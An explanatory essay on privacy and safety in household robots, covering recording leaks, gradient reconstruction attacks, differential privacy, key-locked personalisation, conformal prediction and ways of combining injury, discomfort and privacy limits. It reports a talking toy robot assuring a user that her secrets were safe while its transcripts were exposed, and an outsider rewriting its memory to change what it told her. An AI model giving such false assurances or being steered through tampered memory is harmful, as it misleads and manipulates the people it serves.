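Engineers can set a strict mathematical limit on what an observer learns from a robot's training updates and trained policies. They can do the same for its visible behaviour only in very small problems. Recordings have no such limit, because anyone who obtains a picture of someone's bathroom can see everything the picture shows.

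### Recordings that left the home

In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in pictures that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken inside homes. iRobot needed the labels to train its robots to recognise objects. The workers shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including one of a minor and one of a woman on the toilet, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

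The pictures reached the workers through the company's normal training process, without any hacking. iRobot replied that it had shared no customer data and that the people in the test homes had signed consent agreements. The general agreement allowed the company to use video and images for machine learning, but none of the agreements that testers showed to MIT Technology Review explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images. iRobot says that tests involving labelling have their own terms. It also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the rooms where the robot worked, which is hard to do in a family home. One tester also had to consent on behalf of everyone else who lived there.

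Poor security has exposed many more homes. A hobbyist in Spain who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller accidentally gained access to live video from 7,000 homes, according to Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026). DJI has reportedly fixed the problem.

The security researcher Sammy Azdoufal found a worse case in Eiliko, a talking toy robot. He could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which cites an investigation by The Verge. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children. A reporter bought an Eiliko, talked to it for ten minutes and asked whether it shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

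The service had also drawn conclusions from the conversations. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker who "currently feels isolated" and had trouble trusting her family. Deleting the conversations would not necessarily delete such a profile, which might be more useful to a fraudster than the conversations. Azdoufal could also rewrite the memory of the reporter's robot and change what it told her, so the privacy failure gave an outsider a way to manipulate people.

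Recordings can also end up in legal disputes. In *Your robotic vacuum is a witness*, Fradella, Grispos and Joun (2026) point out that household devices now generate evidence continuously.

### Whether a flow of information fits its setting

How much people mind this depends on the situation. For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 American adults about a home robot that could recognise faces and voices, map the house and connect to the internet. Each person considered seven situations, such as buying the robot for a child or using it for medical care.

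Most participants had few or no privacy concerns about a robot for themselves, but most had at least one concern about a robot for a child. About half worried that housemates who shared a robot with them could access their data. One woman would let a robot remind her to take her pills but not record any health information. Some wanted a light or sound to show when the robot was recording, and a few wanted to cover its sensors or delete what it had collected.

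Most participants were also comfortable buying the robot for an elderly relative, but the relative might feel differently. People can also overlook risks. Only a few participants worried about the robot mapping their home, and none mentioned that an AI model can memorise personal data during training and reveal it later.

Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, helps to explain why the answers varied. It holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. To judge whether it does, one has to know who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. Suppose the woman has asked the robot for tea at 3 a.m. four nights in a row.

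| Who finds out | Terms | Does the flow fit the setting? |
|---|---|---|
| The night carer | To check whether she is unwell | Yes |
| Her daughter | The woman has agreed | Yes |
| Her daughter | The woman doesn't know | Probably not |
| A contractor who labels data | Her daughter signed a general agreement | Probably not |
| An insurer | The manufacturer sold the data | No |

The information is the same in every row, so a filter based only on the information cannot separate the acceptable flows from the others. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, similarly notes that images may be harmless in a warehouse but highly sensitive in a hospital room.

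One response is to have the robot learn each person's privacy norms by interacting with them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* and outline the research it would need. They argue that fixed settings don't work for robots that can draw sensitive conclusions from whatever they happen to see and hear. But a robot has to notice the sleepless nights before it can learn that the woman wants to keep them from her daughter. A list of what she wants to hide, and from whom, would also be very sensitive.

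Researchers have started to test whether AI models can make such judgements. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark for language models, and *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) studied models that also take images. Even a high score would not show that a robot acts on its judgement. The Claude models that were nearly always safe in text still made dangerous mistakes when they controlled a simulated robot.

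### Rebuilding a room from a training update

Federated learning lets a manufacturer improve its robots without collecting their recordings. Each robot keeps its images at home and uses them to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust each weight in the neural network. It sends only the gradient to the company's server, which combines gradients from many homes and sends back an improved policy.

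But the gradient depends on the images, so it contains information about them. In *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, Li, Ding and Zhao (2023) tested how much of that information an observer could recover. They took 240 samples of what a robot saw and did in a simulator with 120 room layouts, including bedrooms and bathrooms. Their software then searched for images that would produce the same gradients.

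The reconstruction method identified the robot's action correctly in all 240 cases, and many of the images it produced were recognisable. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructed colour images averaged 0.73 for one learning algorithm and 0.54 for another. When the robot had only a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours, the reconstructed images averaged 0.91 and 0.96. A depth camera is more private in that it leaves out colours and print, but the shape and size of the room were easier to recover from its images.

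The attack assumed that the company running the server follows the rules but tries to learn all it can, and that it knows the network's structure and weights. The second assumption is realistic, since the company normally has both. The other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in real training. Each gradient came from a single moment, whereas real systems usually average over many, which makes the individual images harder to separate. The network was also untrained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the batches small to preserve the quality of the reconstructions and attacked only two classic algorithms.

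The experiment therefore shows that keeping the images at home is not enough to guarantee privacy, but not that a company could rebuild the woman's bedroom from a modern robot's updates. Larger batches help, as does encryption that lets the server see only the combined update from many homes, but neither sets a limit on how much the result reveals about her.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, does set such a limit. Suppose a company could train the shared policy twice, once with the woman's data and once without. Training includes some randomness, so each run could produce many different policies. The training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

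P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S],

where D and D′ are any two data sets that differ only in one person's data. The smaller ε is, the less difference her data can make. Many practical versions add a small number δ to the right-hand side, which roughly allows for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose someone who sees the finished policy wants to know whether the woman's data went into it, and starts with an estimate of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If ε is 1, seeing the policy can multiply the odds by at most e ≈ 2.72, so the estimate can rise to at most 2.72/3.72 ≈ 73%. An estimate of 10% could rise to at most 23%. The definition's main strength is that the limit on the multiplier holds for any observer, whatever they already know.

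Repeated releases weaken the protection. If the robot sends an update every night with an ε of 0.1, the total after thirty nights is 3 under basic composition, which adds the values. The odds can then grow by a factor of 20, and a 50% guess can rise to 95%. One standard refinement of this rule gives no improvement over thirty nights. Over a year, it reduces the total from 36.5 to about 13.9, with a δ of one in a million, but that would still allow the odds to grow about a millionfold. These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller, but the family would have no useful guarantee.

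The protection also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the company compares data sets that differ in a single night, an ε of 0.1 protects what happened that night, but the woman's habits over a month get only the weaker protection of the total ε.

### The price of the guarantee

Companies usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much any one person can affect the result and then adding random noise. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know the average approach speed that people prefer, and each home's answer lies between 0.1 and 0.3 metres per second. With 10,000 homes, one answer can change the average by at most 0.00002 metres per second. For an ε of 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 metres per second, which is negligible. With only the ten residents of a small care home, the standard deviation would be about 0.28 metres per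 second, which is larger than the 0.2 between the lowest and highest possible answers.

This example assumes that the residents trust the company with their real answers. If they don't, each robot can add the noise before it sends anything, which is called local differential privacy. The error in the average for 10,000 homes then rises to about 0.028 metres per second, a hundred times as much. That might still be acceptable, but the company would need far more homes to detect small differences.

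Theoretical work on reinforcement learning has found the same pattern. It measures how much privacy protection increases regret, which is the reward a system loses while it learns, compared with the best possible policy. In 2020, Giuseppe Vietri, Borja Balle, Akshay Krishnamurthy and Steven Wu studied a system that serves a series of users and learns from each. They used joint differential privacy, which limits how much one user's data can affect what everyone else receives but lets that user's own service depend on it. The extra regret was modest and became a smaller share of the total as the number of users grew. In 2021, Evrard Garcelon and colleagues showed that local differential privacy has a larger effect, because it multiplies the regret. With their algorithm, halving ε roughly doubles the main part of the regret.

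Both results are for problems with a limited number of states, which are far simpler than controlling an arm from camera images. They also fit a home poorly, because a method that protects each user in a long series gives less protection to one woman who provides the data every day. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, observe that budgeting ε in complex interactions is still difficult with such methods. They cite a method with a 67.2% probability of privacy failure on a task of recognising handwritten digits. If that is an attacker's chance of guessing correctly when a coin toss would succeed half the time, it corresponds to an ε of about 0.7, which is fairly strong protection.

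Differential privacy also doesn't prevent people from applying general knowledge to her. Suppose data from other homes show that people who ask for tea at 3 a.m. are often in pain. A neighbour who hears the robot at that hour can then guess she is in pain, even if her own data never left the house.

### A key for each person's preferences

Differential privacy tightly limits how much a shared policy depends on any one person, so it can't tailor that policy to the woman's taste for weak tea with two sugars. A personalised policy has to contain her preferences, and anyone who runs it can discover them by watching what it does. A trained policy can also reveal where it was trained. Li and colleagues cite a study that reconstructed a map of the training environment from the policy alone.

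Christie and colleagues developed PRoP, which ties each person's preferences to a key, such as a password. A small extra network turns the key k into a list of numbers δ(k), and the policy multiplies some of its internal signals by them. One layer of the policy, which would normally calculate f(Wz + b) from incoming signals z, instead calculates

f(W diag(δ(k)) z + b).

The robot makes her tea weak with two sugars if it is given the right key, and the standard way if it is given a wrong key or none. Training penalises the network if her key fails to produce her preferences, or if other keys, including those that differ from hers in a single bit, produce anything except the standard behaviour.

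The researchers compared PRoP with two other network designs in simulated tests of imitation, reinforcement learning and image recognition. In the reinforcement learning test, the key determined where an arm had to reach. PRoP generally followed the right key more accurately than the other designs and revealed less when the key was nearly right.

Twelve people with an average age of 23 then chose passwords and ordered sandwiches, which a real robot arm assembled. The arm ran each design with the person's own key, a random key and a key that was one bit off. PRoP had the best average results, but with so few people not all the differences were statistically significant, and its reduction in leaks was significant compared with only one of the two alternatives. In a separate image-recognition test, a single network handled about 16 users before its performance fell, so a home with 40 residents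 might need several.

The paper refers to privacy guarantees, but it supports them only with tests on particular wrong keys, not with a formal limit like ε that would cover every possible observer. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys, of which there are about 4.3 billion. A computer testing one key per microsecond would try them all in 72 minutes. The 128-bit keys from the simulations would make such a search hopeless, but only if people chose them at random. The researchers also suggest using a face or a voice as the key, although neither is secret.

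A stronger alternative is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a neural network on encrypted data. In the researchers' tests it was up to ten million times slower. At that rate, a decision that normally takes a millisecond would take almost three hours. PRoP is a reasonable way to stop a housemate from casually finding out what the woman likes, but it should not be her only protection against a determined attacker who has a copy of the policy.

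### Hiding a fact from someone who is watching

Even a perfect key doesn't hide what other people see the robot do for the woman. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) treats this as a planning problem. The robot has to reach its goal while an observer watches, and a designer writes an information stipulation, a rule about what the observer must and must not find out.

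The model assumes the cleverest possible observer, who keeps track of every situation that fits what he has seen so far. The stipulation is a logical formula about this set of situations, and a plan is acceptable only if the formula stays true throughout every possible run.

Suppose the robot brings the woman tea every evening and sometimes medicine as well, and a neighbour sits in the corridor. The stipulation could require that the neighbour can never be certain whether the robot is bringing medicine. The robot breaks this rule if it stops at the medicine cabinet only when she needs a pill. It can satisfy the rule by stopping there every evening and always carrying a covered tray, though some of those stops will be unnecessary.

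In the paper's example, a robot inspects a nuclear site. The observer has to learn whether radioactivity is high but must never learn what type of facility it is. The robot needs to know the type because that determines where it takes the measurement. On a 3-by-4 grid, the software found a suitable plan in 11 seconds.

That search assumed the observer knew nothing about the robot's plan. The model also covers observers who know that the robot is heading for a goal, know several plans it might be using, or know the exact plan. This matters in the corridor because a carer may have told the neighbour how the robot works.

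A harder version also searches for a disclosure policy, which determines which of the robot's actions and observations look the same to the observer. When the researchers searched for a plan and a disclosure policy together, against an observer who knew the plan, they found no answer to the inspection problem in a reasonable time. They used a smaller problem instead, in which a robot moved around a five-sided track and made at least one unnecessary lap to hide where it was. A home has far more possible situations than either example, so these guarantees are far from practical use there.

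The stipulation also deals only with what is possible, not how likely it is. If the woman takes medicine on 29 evenings out of 30, the neighbour can't rule out that she skipped it on a given evening, but he will be right about 97% of the time if he always guesses that she took it.

### Whether privacy can be one more cost

Engineers could try to limit leaks the way they limit collisions, by giving each one a score and capping the total. This works fairly well for training updates, where they can count a privacy loss of ε for each update against a lifetime budget. With a budget of 3 and a loss of 0.1 per night, the robot would have to stop sending updates after thirty nights.

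An ordinary constrained Markov decision process would not enforce that budget, because it limits the average cost per episode. If one night is an episode and the limit is 0.1, the robot can send an update every night for years and still comply. The engineers would have to include the amount already used in the robot's state and make the remaining budget a hard limit.

They also can't rely on the Lagrangian method, which corrects a violation only after it has happened. That is acceptable for small bumps in a simulator. But if a photograph of the woman has reached a social media group, a month without leaks lowers the average number of leaks without removing the photograph from the group.

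The harm from a recording also depends on who sees it and what they already know. Her carer would learn nothing new from a picture of her pill box, but a neighbour could learn a great deal. Facts can also reveal more together than separately. The neighbour may learn little from a pharmacy van that comes on Tuesdays, or from a robot that visits her room more often on some days. But if the extra visits always follow the van, he has probably learned that she has started a new treatment. A system that scored each fact separately could give both a cost of zero.

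Measuring the cost can itself intrude on privacy, because software has to capture and examine the camera frames that show the woman undressed in order to count them. A cost can still teach the robot useful habits, such as turning its camera away when she isn't using it. But preventing recordings protects privacy much more reliably than assigning them a cost.

### The case for not collecting the data

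Data minimisation, which European data-protection law requires, means collecting only the data a task needs and keeping it no longer than necessary. To hand over a cup, the robot needs the position of the woman's hand, which takes three numbers. A single colour image at the low resolution used in the gradient experiment contains 67,500 numbers. The robot could calculate the position on board and discard the image a fraction of a second later, so that no contractor could share it.

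This protection is also easier to understand than the privacy budget ε, which the woman can't inspect. She can see whether a shutter covers the lens. Bell and colleagues recommend physical shutters and status lights, and endorse a proposal that cameras on social robots be off by default.

Manufacturers object that robots need data from real homes to improve. After the Roomba leak, iRobot's chief executive defended collecting images as the way its robots became smart. Some of this training could instead use computer-generated homes, as SafeVLA did, or mock apartments with paid actors who know that strangers will see the footage. These alternatives probably can't replace every kind of data. If a company needs images from real homes, it could at least remove people from the images before anyone outside the home sees them.

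Some tasks also require the robot to know sensitive information. Zhang, Shell and O'Kane criticise methods that keep a robot from learning a secret, because their inspection robot could not do its job that way. The tea robot can't bring the woman's medicine without knowing that she takes it, and it can't avoid hitting her without tracking her body. But it can know these things without revealing them to the manufacturer.

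Even small amounts of data can reveal a lot if someone keeps them. Months of hand positions could show that a user's tremor is getting worse. But if the robot deleted everything immediately, nobody could check later whether it had struck her wrist. A reasonable compromise is a log of positions and forces, without images, that stays in the home and is overwritten after a week unless she or her carer reports an accident.

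## Do tests with simulated people predict behaviour with real ones?

Training in simulation lets a robot make its early mistakes without hurting anyone, but some safety methods depend much more than others on how realistic the simulated people are. A policy trained under a limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 cups handed over meets that limit only for the people in the simulator. If they always wait with an open palm, the robot can learn to rush the last few centimetres and may then hit a real person who reaches for the cup early. A shield depends less on the simulation because it uses only the person's current position and a limit on how fast they can move.

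A robot's collision rate can rise sharply when pedestrians behave differently from those it trained with. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to cross a crowd. Robots trained among pedestrians who avoided them collided in 0.93% of tests with similar pedestrians, but in 49.52% of tests with pedestrians who ignored them. Robots trained among pedestrians who ignored them collided less often with both kinds, in 2.93% of tests with pedestrians who ignored them and 0.08% of tests with pedestrians who avoided them.

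### How simulators represent people

Crowd simulators usually make pedestrians follow fixed rules. Under optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each pedestrian chooses the collision-free velocity closest to the one she wants, assuming that others do their share of the avoiding. In a social-force model, simulated forces pull her toward her goal and push her away from other people. Yao and colleagues simulated 20 ORCA pedestrians in a 12-metre square.

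Changing the model of pedestrian behaviour can change how robot controllers rank in simulation, as it did for some controllers in *PopNavShift* (2026). The simulated pedestrians in that study were plain discs, without walking frames or other aids.

Using recordings of real people avoids having to invent rules for how simulated people move, but it brings other problems. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) rebuilt street scenes from videos that people filmed while walking. When the researchers replayed the path of the person filming, the simulator counted a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of episodes, although presumably few of the people filming had really bumped into anyone.

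*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) simulates people working close to robot arms by replaying motion-capture recordings of people doing the task. In some earlier simulators for handovers and care, the person hardly moved. The new simulator picks a recording at random for each episode and slightly varies where the person stands and which way they face.

A recording can't know when the robot will arrive with the cup, so the simulator adds idle movements. When the recording reaches the moment t_I at which the person starts to wait, the simulator replays it at the time

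t_I + Σ v_i sin(ω_i (t − t_I)),

where t is the time in the episode and the simulator picks the sizes v_i and frequencies ω_i at random. With a single wave of 0.5 seconds, her hand drifts back and forth through the half second before and after t_I. Once the robot has delivered the object, the recording continues.

The suite has eight tasks, and Thumm and colleagues reported results for six, using a simulated Schunk arm with SARA shield switched on.

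| Task | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target near a person | 12 | Solved |
| Pick up and place an object near a person | 12 | Solved, with nearly 100% success for the best method |
| Lift an object together | 9 | Partly solved |
| Hand an object to a person | 15 | Partly solved |
| Take an object from a person | 11 | Not solved |
| Stack objects together | 8 | Not solved |
| Hold an object for inspection | 8 | None reported |
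| Hammer together | 11 | None reported |

The tasks were hardest when they combined difficult handling with complex human movement. The tea handover belongs in the fourth row, so the robot had not fully learned it, even with a shield and a cooperative recorded person.

With so few recordings, a robot might memorise them. To check, the researchers used seven of the nine recordings to train robots to lift an object, then tested them on the other two, repeating this with five different splits. Success was only slightly lower on the unfamiliar recordings. This is good evidence against memorisation, but the unfamiliar people were still recordings. A recorded person doesn't flinch when the robot jerks towards her face, and she is no more nervous in the next episode. Simulated pedestrians programmed with rules can respond to a robot, but only in the ways the rules allow.

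### People adapt to the robot

Real people change their behaviour as they get to know a robot. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), 45 people online and 10 in person drove near an autonomous car that earned reward for slowing them down. Each had 36 encounters with it, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At first the car could get them to yield, but over time they learned to ignore or avoid it. A test that stopped after the first few encounters would have overstated the car's influence on them.

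The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that pedestrians may negotiate with a robot or deliberately block it in ways missing from curated datasets. Even comparing two policies with the same volunteers is difficult, because people respond differently to the first and last models they meet, as *Ratatouille* (2025) points out.

A robot that keeps learning adds a second source of change. Suppose the tea robot learns to stop whenever the woman reaches across its path. She notices and starts reaching across more often, perhaps without looking. The robot then collects data on her bolder behaviour and adjusts its policy again, so she has a new policy to get used to. In *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, Yu (2026) observes that successful learning itself violates the Markov decision process's assumption that the probabilities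 of what happens next stay fixed.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to set a safety margin. Suppose the tea robot predicts where the woman's hand will be in half a second. Engineers record 19 handovers and measure the prediction error in each. They want a circle that will contain her hand in the next handover with 90% probability.

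1. They sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest.
2. They calculate (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, rounding up if the result is not a whole number.
3. They take the 18th smallest error, which might be 11 centimetres.
4. They draw a circle with a radius of 11 centimetres around the next prediction, and the robot stays out of it.

The next handover produces a twentieth error. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the errors are ranked by size. It falls outside the circle only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. In general, the next error is no larger than the k-th smallest of n earlier errors with probability k/(n + 1), according to a lemma in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025).

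The method works with any predictor, because a bad one only makes the circle larger. But higher coverage requires more data. The engineers would need at least 99 recorded errors for 99% coverage and 9,999 for the 99.99% that the camera-based shield from Munich used. The 90% is also an average over the sets of 19 handovers that they might have recorded. For any one set, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%.

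### How feedback breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 errors is equally likely. This assumption fails if the woman behaves differently in the twentieth handover, and the circle can cause this. The engineers recorded the 19 handovers with a robot that had no circle to avoid. The new robot hesitates at the edge of the circle, so she leans forward and grabs the cup, and the error is 25 centimetres.

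In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift, because a change in the robot's controller causes it. They propose recalibrating with the new controller and repeating this until the circle stops changing. Their proof that it will stop changing assumes that people react weakly enough to changes in the circle.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) also protect the first runs after each change, in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. They set the new radius to at least

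q + β × (largest change in the robot's commands),

where q is the radius calculated from the latest data and β limits how far a person's path can shift for each unit of change. If q is 0.5 metres, β is 2 metres per metre per second, and the new policy changes the robot's speed by at most 0.1 metres per second, the radius is 0.7 metres.

They tested this on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, using a predictor that ignored her reaction. When they calculated q only once, coverage fell to nearly zero. When they recalculated q but left out the β term, coverage was nearly zero in the early rounds and then recovered. When they recalculated q and included the β term, coverage stayed at the 90% target.

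The result supports the mathematics, but it would be hard to use in a home. The experiment used 1,000 runs for each policy update. The tea robot, making six cups a day, would need more than five months for each one, and the woman might change for other reasons in that time. Nobody knows her β either, and it could be small on most days but very large when the robot startles her.

### Whether safety methods fail together

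Yu divides the field into four groups of methods. They learn how a robot should yield to force, learn from demonstrations and feedback, model the person as a partner with a stable strategy, or certify safety. He argues that human adaptation undermines the assumptions of all four at once. As a person adapts, fixed settings stop suiting her, old demonstrations no longer represent her, her strategy changes, and conformal guarantees lose the exchangeable data they require.

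If this is right, adding safety layers protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a learned policy and a conformal safety check each fail in 1 of 100 handovers. If the failures are independent, both fail together in 1 of 10,000 handovers. But if both fail in the same handovers, the ones where the woman does something new, they still fail together in 1 of 100.

Yu says that, to his knowledge, nobody has tested the claim. He proposes an experiment that would record the errors of each part separately while a user adapts to the robot. If the two sets of errors don't rise together, the claim is wrong.

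The argument is persuasive for layers that learn from the same past behaviour. It is weaker for SARA shield, because the shield's assumption about speed holds as long as the woman's hand stays under 1.6 metres per second, even if her habits change completely.

### Methods that adapt while the robot runs

Adaptive conformal methods give up the fixed set of past errors and correct the margin continuously. After each prediction, the software applies the rule

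new radius = old radius + γ × (miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of misses and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 metres, each miss adds 9 centimetres and each success removes 1. The radius therefore settles where about one prediction in ten misses, even if people keep changing. But this holds only over the long run, and the misses may cluster in the seconds after someone does something new, when a collision is most likely.

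Yao and colleagues combined this rule with constrained reinforcement learning by penalising the robot whenever it entered one of the circles. The robot reached its goal in 96.93% of tests. When a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to 2 metres per second, its success rate fell to 87.17%. The success rate of an older learning method without the circles fell from 86.11% to 73.17%.

In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) tested the same method on harder changes. Their own version replaces the circles with ellipses, which can stretch in the direction where predictions are worst. It also adjusts the penalty according to the worst 5% of recent episodes.

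| Simulated crowd | Yao and colleagues: success / collisions | Li and colleagues: success / collisions |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 97.3% / 2.7% | 97.8% / 2.2% |
| Streams of people crossing the route | 70.6% / 26.8% | 77.7% / 21.4% |
| Streams merging on the route | 77.4% / 19.9% | 84.8% / 13.3% |
| People speeding up partway | 69.8% / 30.1% | 75.4% / 24.3% |

The ellipses helped in every new situation, but collisions were still 6 to 11 times as common as in the familiar crowd. Both shapes were also too small when they were most needed. At one point in the crossing streams, the circles contained only 52% of people's true positions and the ellipses 74%, against a target of 90%. One reason is that the researchers capped the size of both shapes, which cancels the coverage guarantee.

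In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) added a runtime check. The robot tests its planned path against adaptive margins and, if the path fails, looks for a safer manoeuvre or brakes. They proved that the long-run share of moments when the robot is too close to someone is at most the target rate plus the share of moments when it has failed to detect a person or has no action that passes the check. In a crowded corridor, the robot could often have no such action.

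All three teams also ran their software on real robots, but these were demonstrations, and the teams gave no collision rates for them. The simulated rates don't apply directly to real people, because many pedestrians would step aside.

### What a test without accidents can show

Guo and colleagues' robot had no collisions in seven of nine simulated settings, but they ran only ten trials in each. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

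p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without an accident | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 360 | 0.8% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten trials without a collision are therefore only weak evidence that a robot is safe. In one of the other settings, the same method collided in one of ten trials in the main comparison and two of ten in a later one. To support a claim that the tea robot meets its limit of 5 collisions per 1,000 cups, engineers would need about 600 handovers without a collision.

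The trials also have to be independent, and repeated handovers to the same person are not. ContactRL's 360 handovers involved only 12 volunteers, and even 360 independent trials would be too few to confirm its simulated violation rate. If safety depends mostly on the person receiving the object, the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to 360, and up to 22% of people could be at risk. A simulator can run millions of independent trials, but they put an upper bound on the collision rate only for simulated people.

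### How a proof moves the doubt

Because SARA shield comes with a proof, engineers can test whether the proof's assumptions hold instead of retesting the policy after every update. For example, they can measure how fast people's hands move. If none of 3,000 independent reaches exceeds 1.6 metres per second, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 reaches do. They can keep using that result after the policy changes, and nobody has to stand near an untested robot to produce it.

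The measurements still have to include the right people and their sudden movements, and someone who has learned that the robot always stops may start reaching faster around it. But engineers can measure hand speed directly and add a margin. They can't do that nearly as well for β in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' proof, because they would have to test a person with many different robot behaviours to find the strongest reaction.

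Discomfort has no fixed limit comparable to a maximum hand speed. A robot's approach that frightens someone in March may bore them by June, or the reverse, so engineers can only find out by asking them again.

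## Can one robot keep physical, social and privacy limits together?

The tea robot has to stay within its limits on injury, discomfort and recording during the same handover, and a change that reduces one risk can increase another. If it moves more slowly, a collision will be gentler, but its camera will spend longer pointed at the woman in the armchair. Engineers therefore need a rule for choosing between policies when none is best on all three.

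### Three rules for combining limits

Suppose the robot can serve tea in three ways and has to use the same one for every cup. The quick way takes a few seconds. The careful way is slower and uses the camera more. In the watchful way, the robot films the person's whole body and hovers until her hand is still, which some people find unnerving. All the figures, including the limits, are invented.

| | Quick | Careful | Watchful | Limit |
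|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the task, per cup | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 | none |
| Collisions per 1,000 cups | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Complaints of discomfort per 1,000 cups | 20 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Seconds of video kept per cup | 2 | 5 | 30 | 10 |

A weighted sum turns everything into points:

maximise J_R − w_I J_I − w_S J_S − w_P J_P,

where J_R is the expected reward, the other three totals are the expected costs for injury, social harm and privacy, and each w is a weight. With 100 points off per collision, 5 per complaint and 0.01 per second of video, the quick way scores 8.28, the careful way 7.90 and the watchful way 7.30. The robot chooses the quick way, although it causes too many collisions. The careful way would win only if the weight on collisions were between 195 and 300.

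Robots in current research still learn from sums like this. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives a robot 1 point for reaching its goal and deducts 0.5 for hitting a person. It also deducts up to 0.025 points for each quarter-second the robot spends within 0.2 metres of someone, so almost touching a person for five seconds loses the robot as many points as hitting them.

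Separate limits, as in a constrained Markov decision process, don't let a gain in one place pay for a breach in another:

maximise J_R subject to J_I ≤ d_I, J_S ≤ d_S and J_P ≤ d_P.

Only the careful way meets all three limits, so the robot chooses it.

A strict order puts injury first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by repeated narrowing. Written for costs, the rule is

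Π_{i+1} = the policies in Π_i whose cost J_i is within ε_i of the lowest possible,

where Π_i is the set of policies still in the running and ε_i is a tolerance. With no tolerance, the robot chooses the watchful way because it causes the fewest collisions, and it never gets as far as comparing complaints or video. Engineers don't have to know beforehand what level of safety is achievable, which is an advantage over a fixed limit. But the algorithms that Skalse and colleagues developed don't guarantee safety during learning.

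A strict order also has an awkward consequence. A robot that never leaves its charging dock hits nobody, so it beats all three ways of serving tea. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids this by counting only the excess over a threshold:

excess = max(risk − threshold, 0).

With the limits in the table as thresholds, neither the careful way nor the watchful way exceeds the limit for injury. The robot then compares complaints, where the watchful way is 10 over the limit, and chooses the careful way. A robot that stayed in its dock would also exceed no limit, so the task must be ranked along with the harms. Training with such thresholds is difficult. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier approaches as heuristics without guarantees, which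 could fail to reach the goal at all.

### When no policy meets every limit

Suppose the woman's family lowers the limit on video from 10 seconds per cup to 4. The quick way still causes too many collisions, and the other two now keep too much video. Alternating among the three doesn't help, because any mixture with at most 5 collisions per 1,000 cups keeps an average of at least 4.25 seconds of video per cup.

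A weighted sum gives no sign that anything is wrong, and the robot carries on with the quick way. With separate limits, the Lagrangian method keeps raising the multiplier, or weight, on any limit the robot breaks. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) shows that the weights on limits that can't be met approach infinity. The reward for serving tea then hardly counts, so the robot may stop serving it well and still break a limit.

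*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes infeasibility either to badly designed limits or to a policy that has not been trained well enough. A rising multiplier could result from either, so engineers may not recognise the cause straight away.

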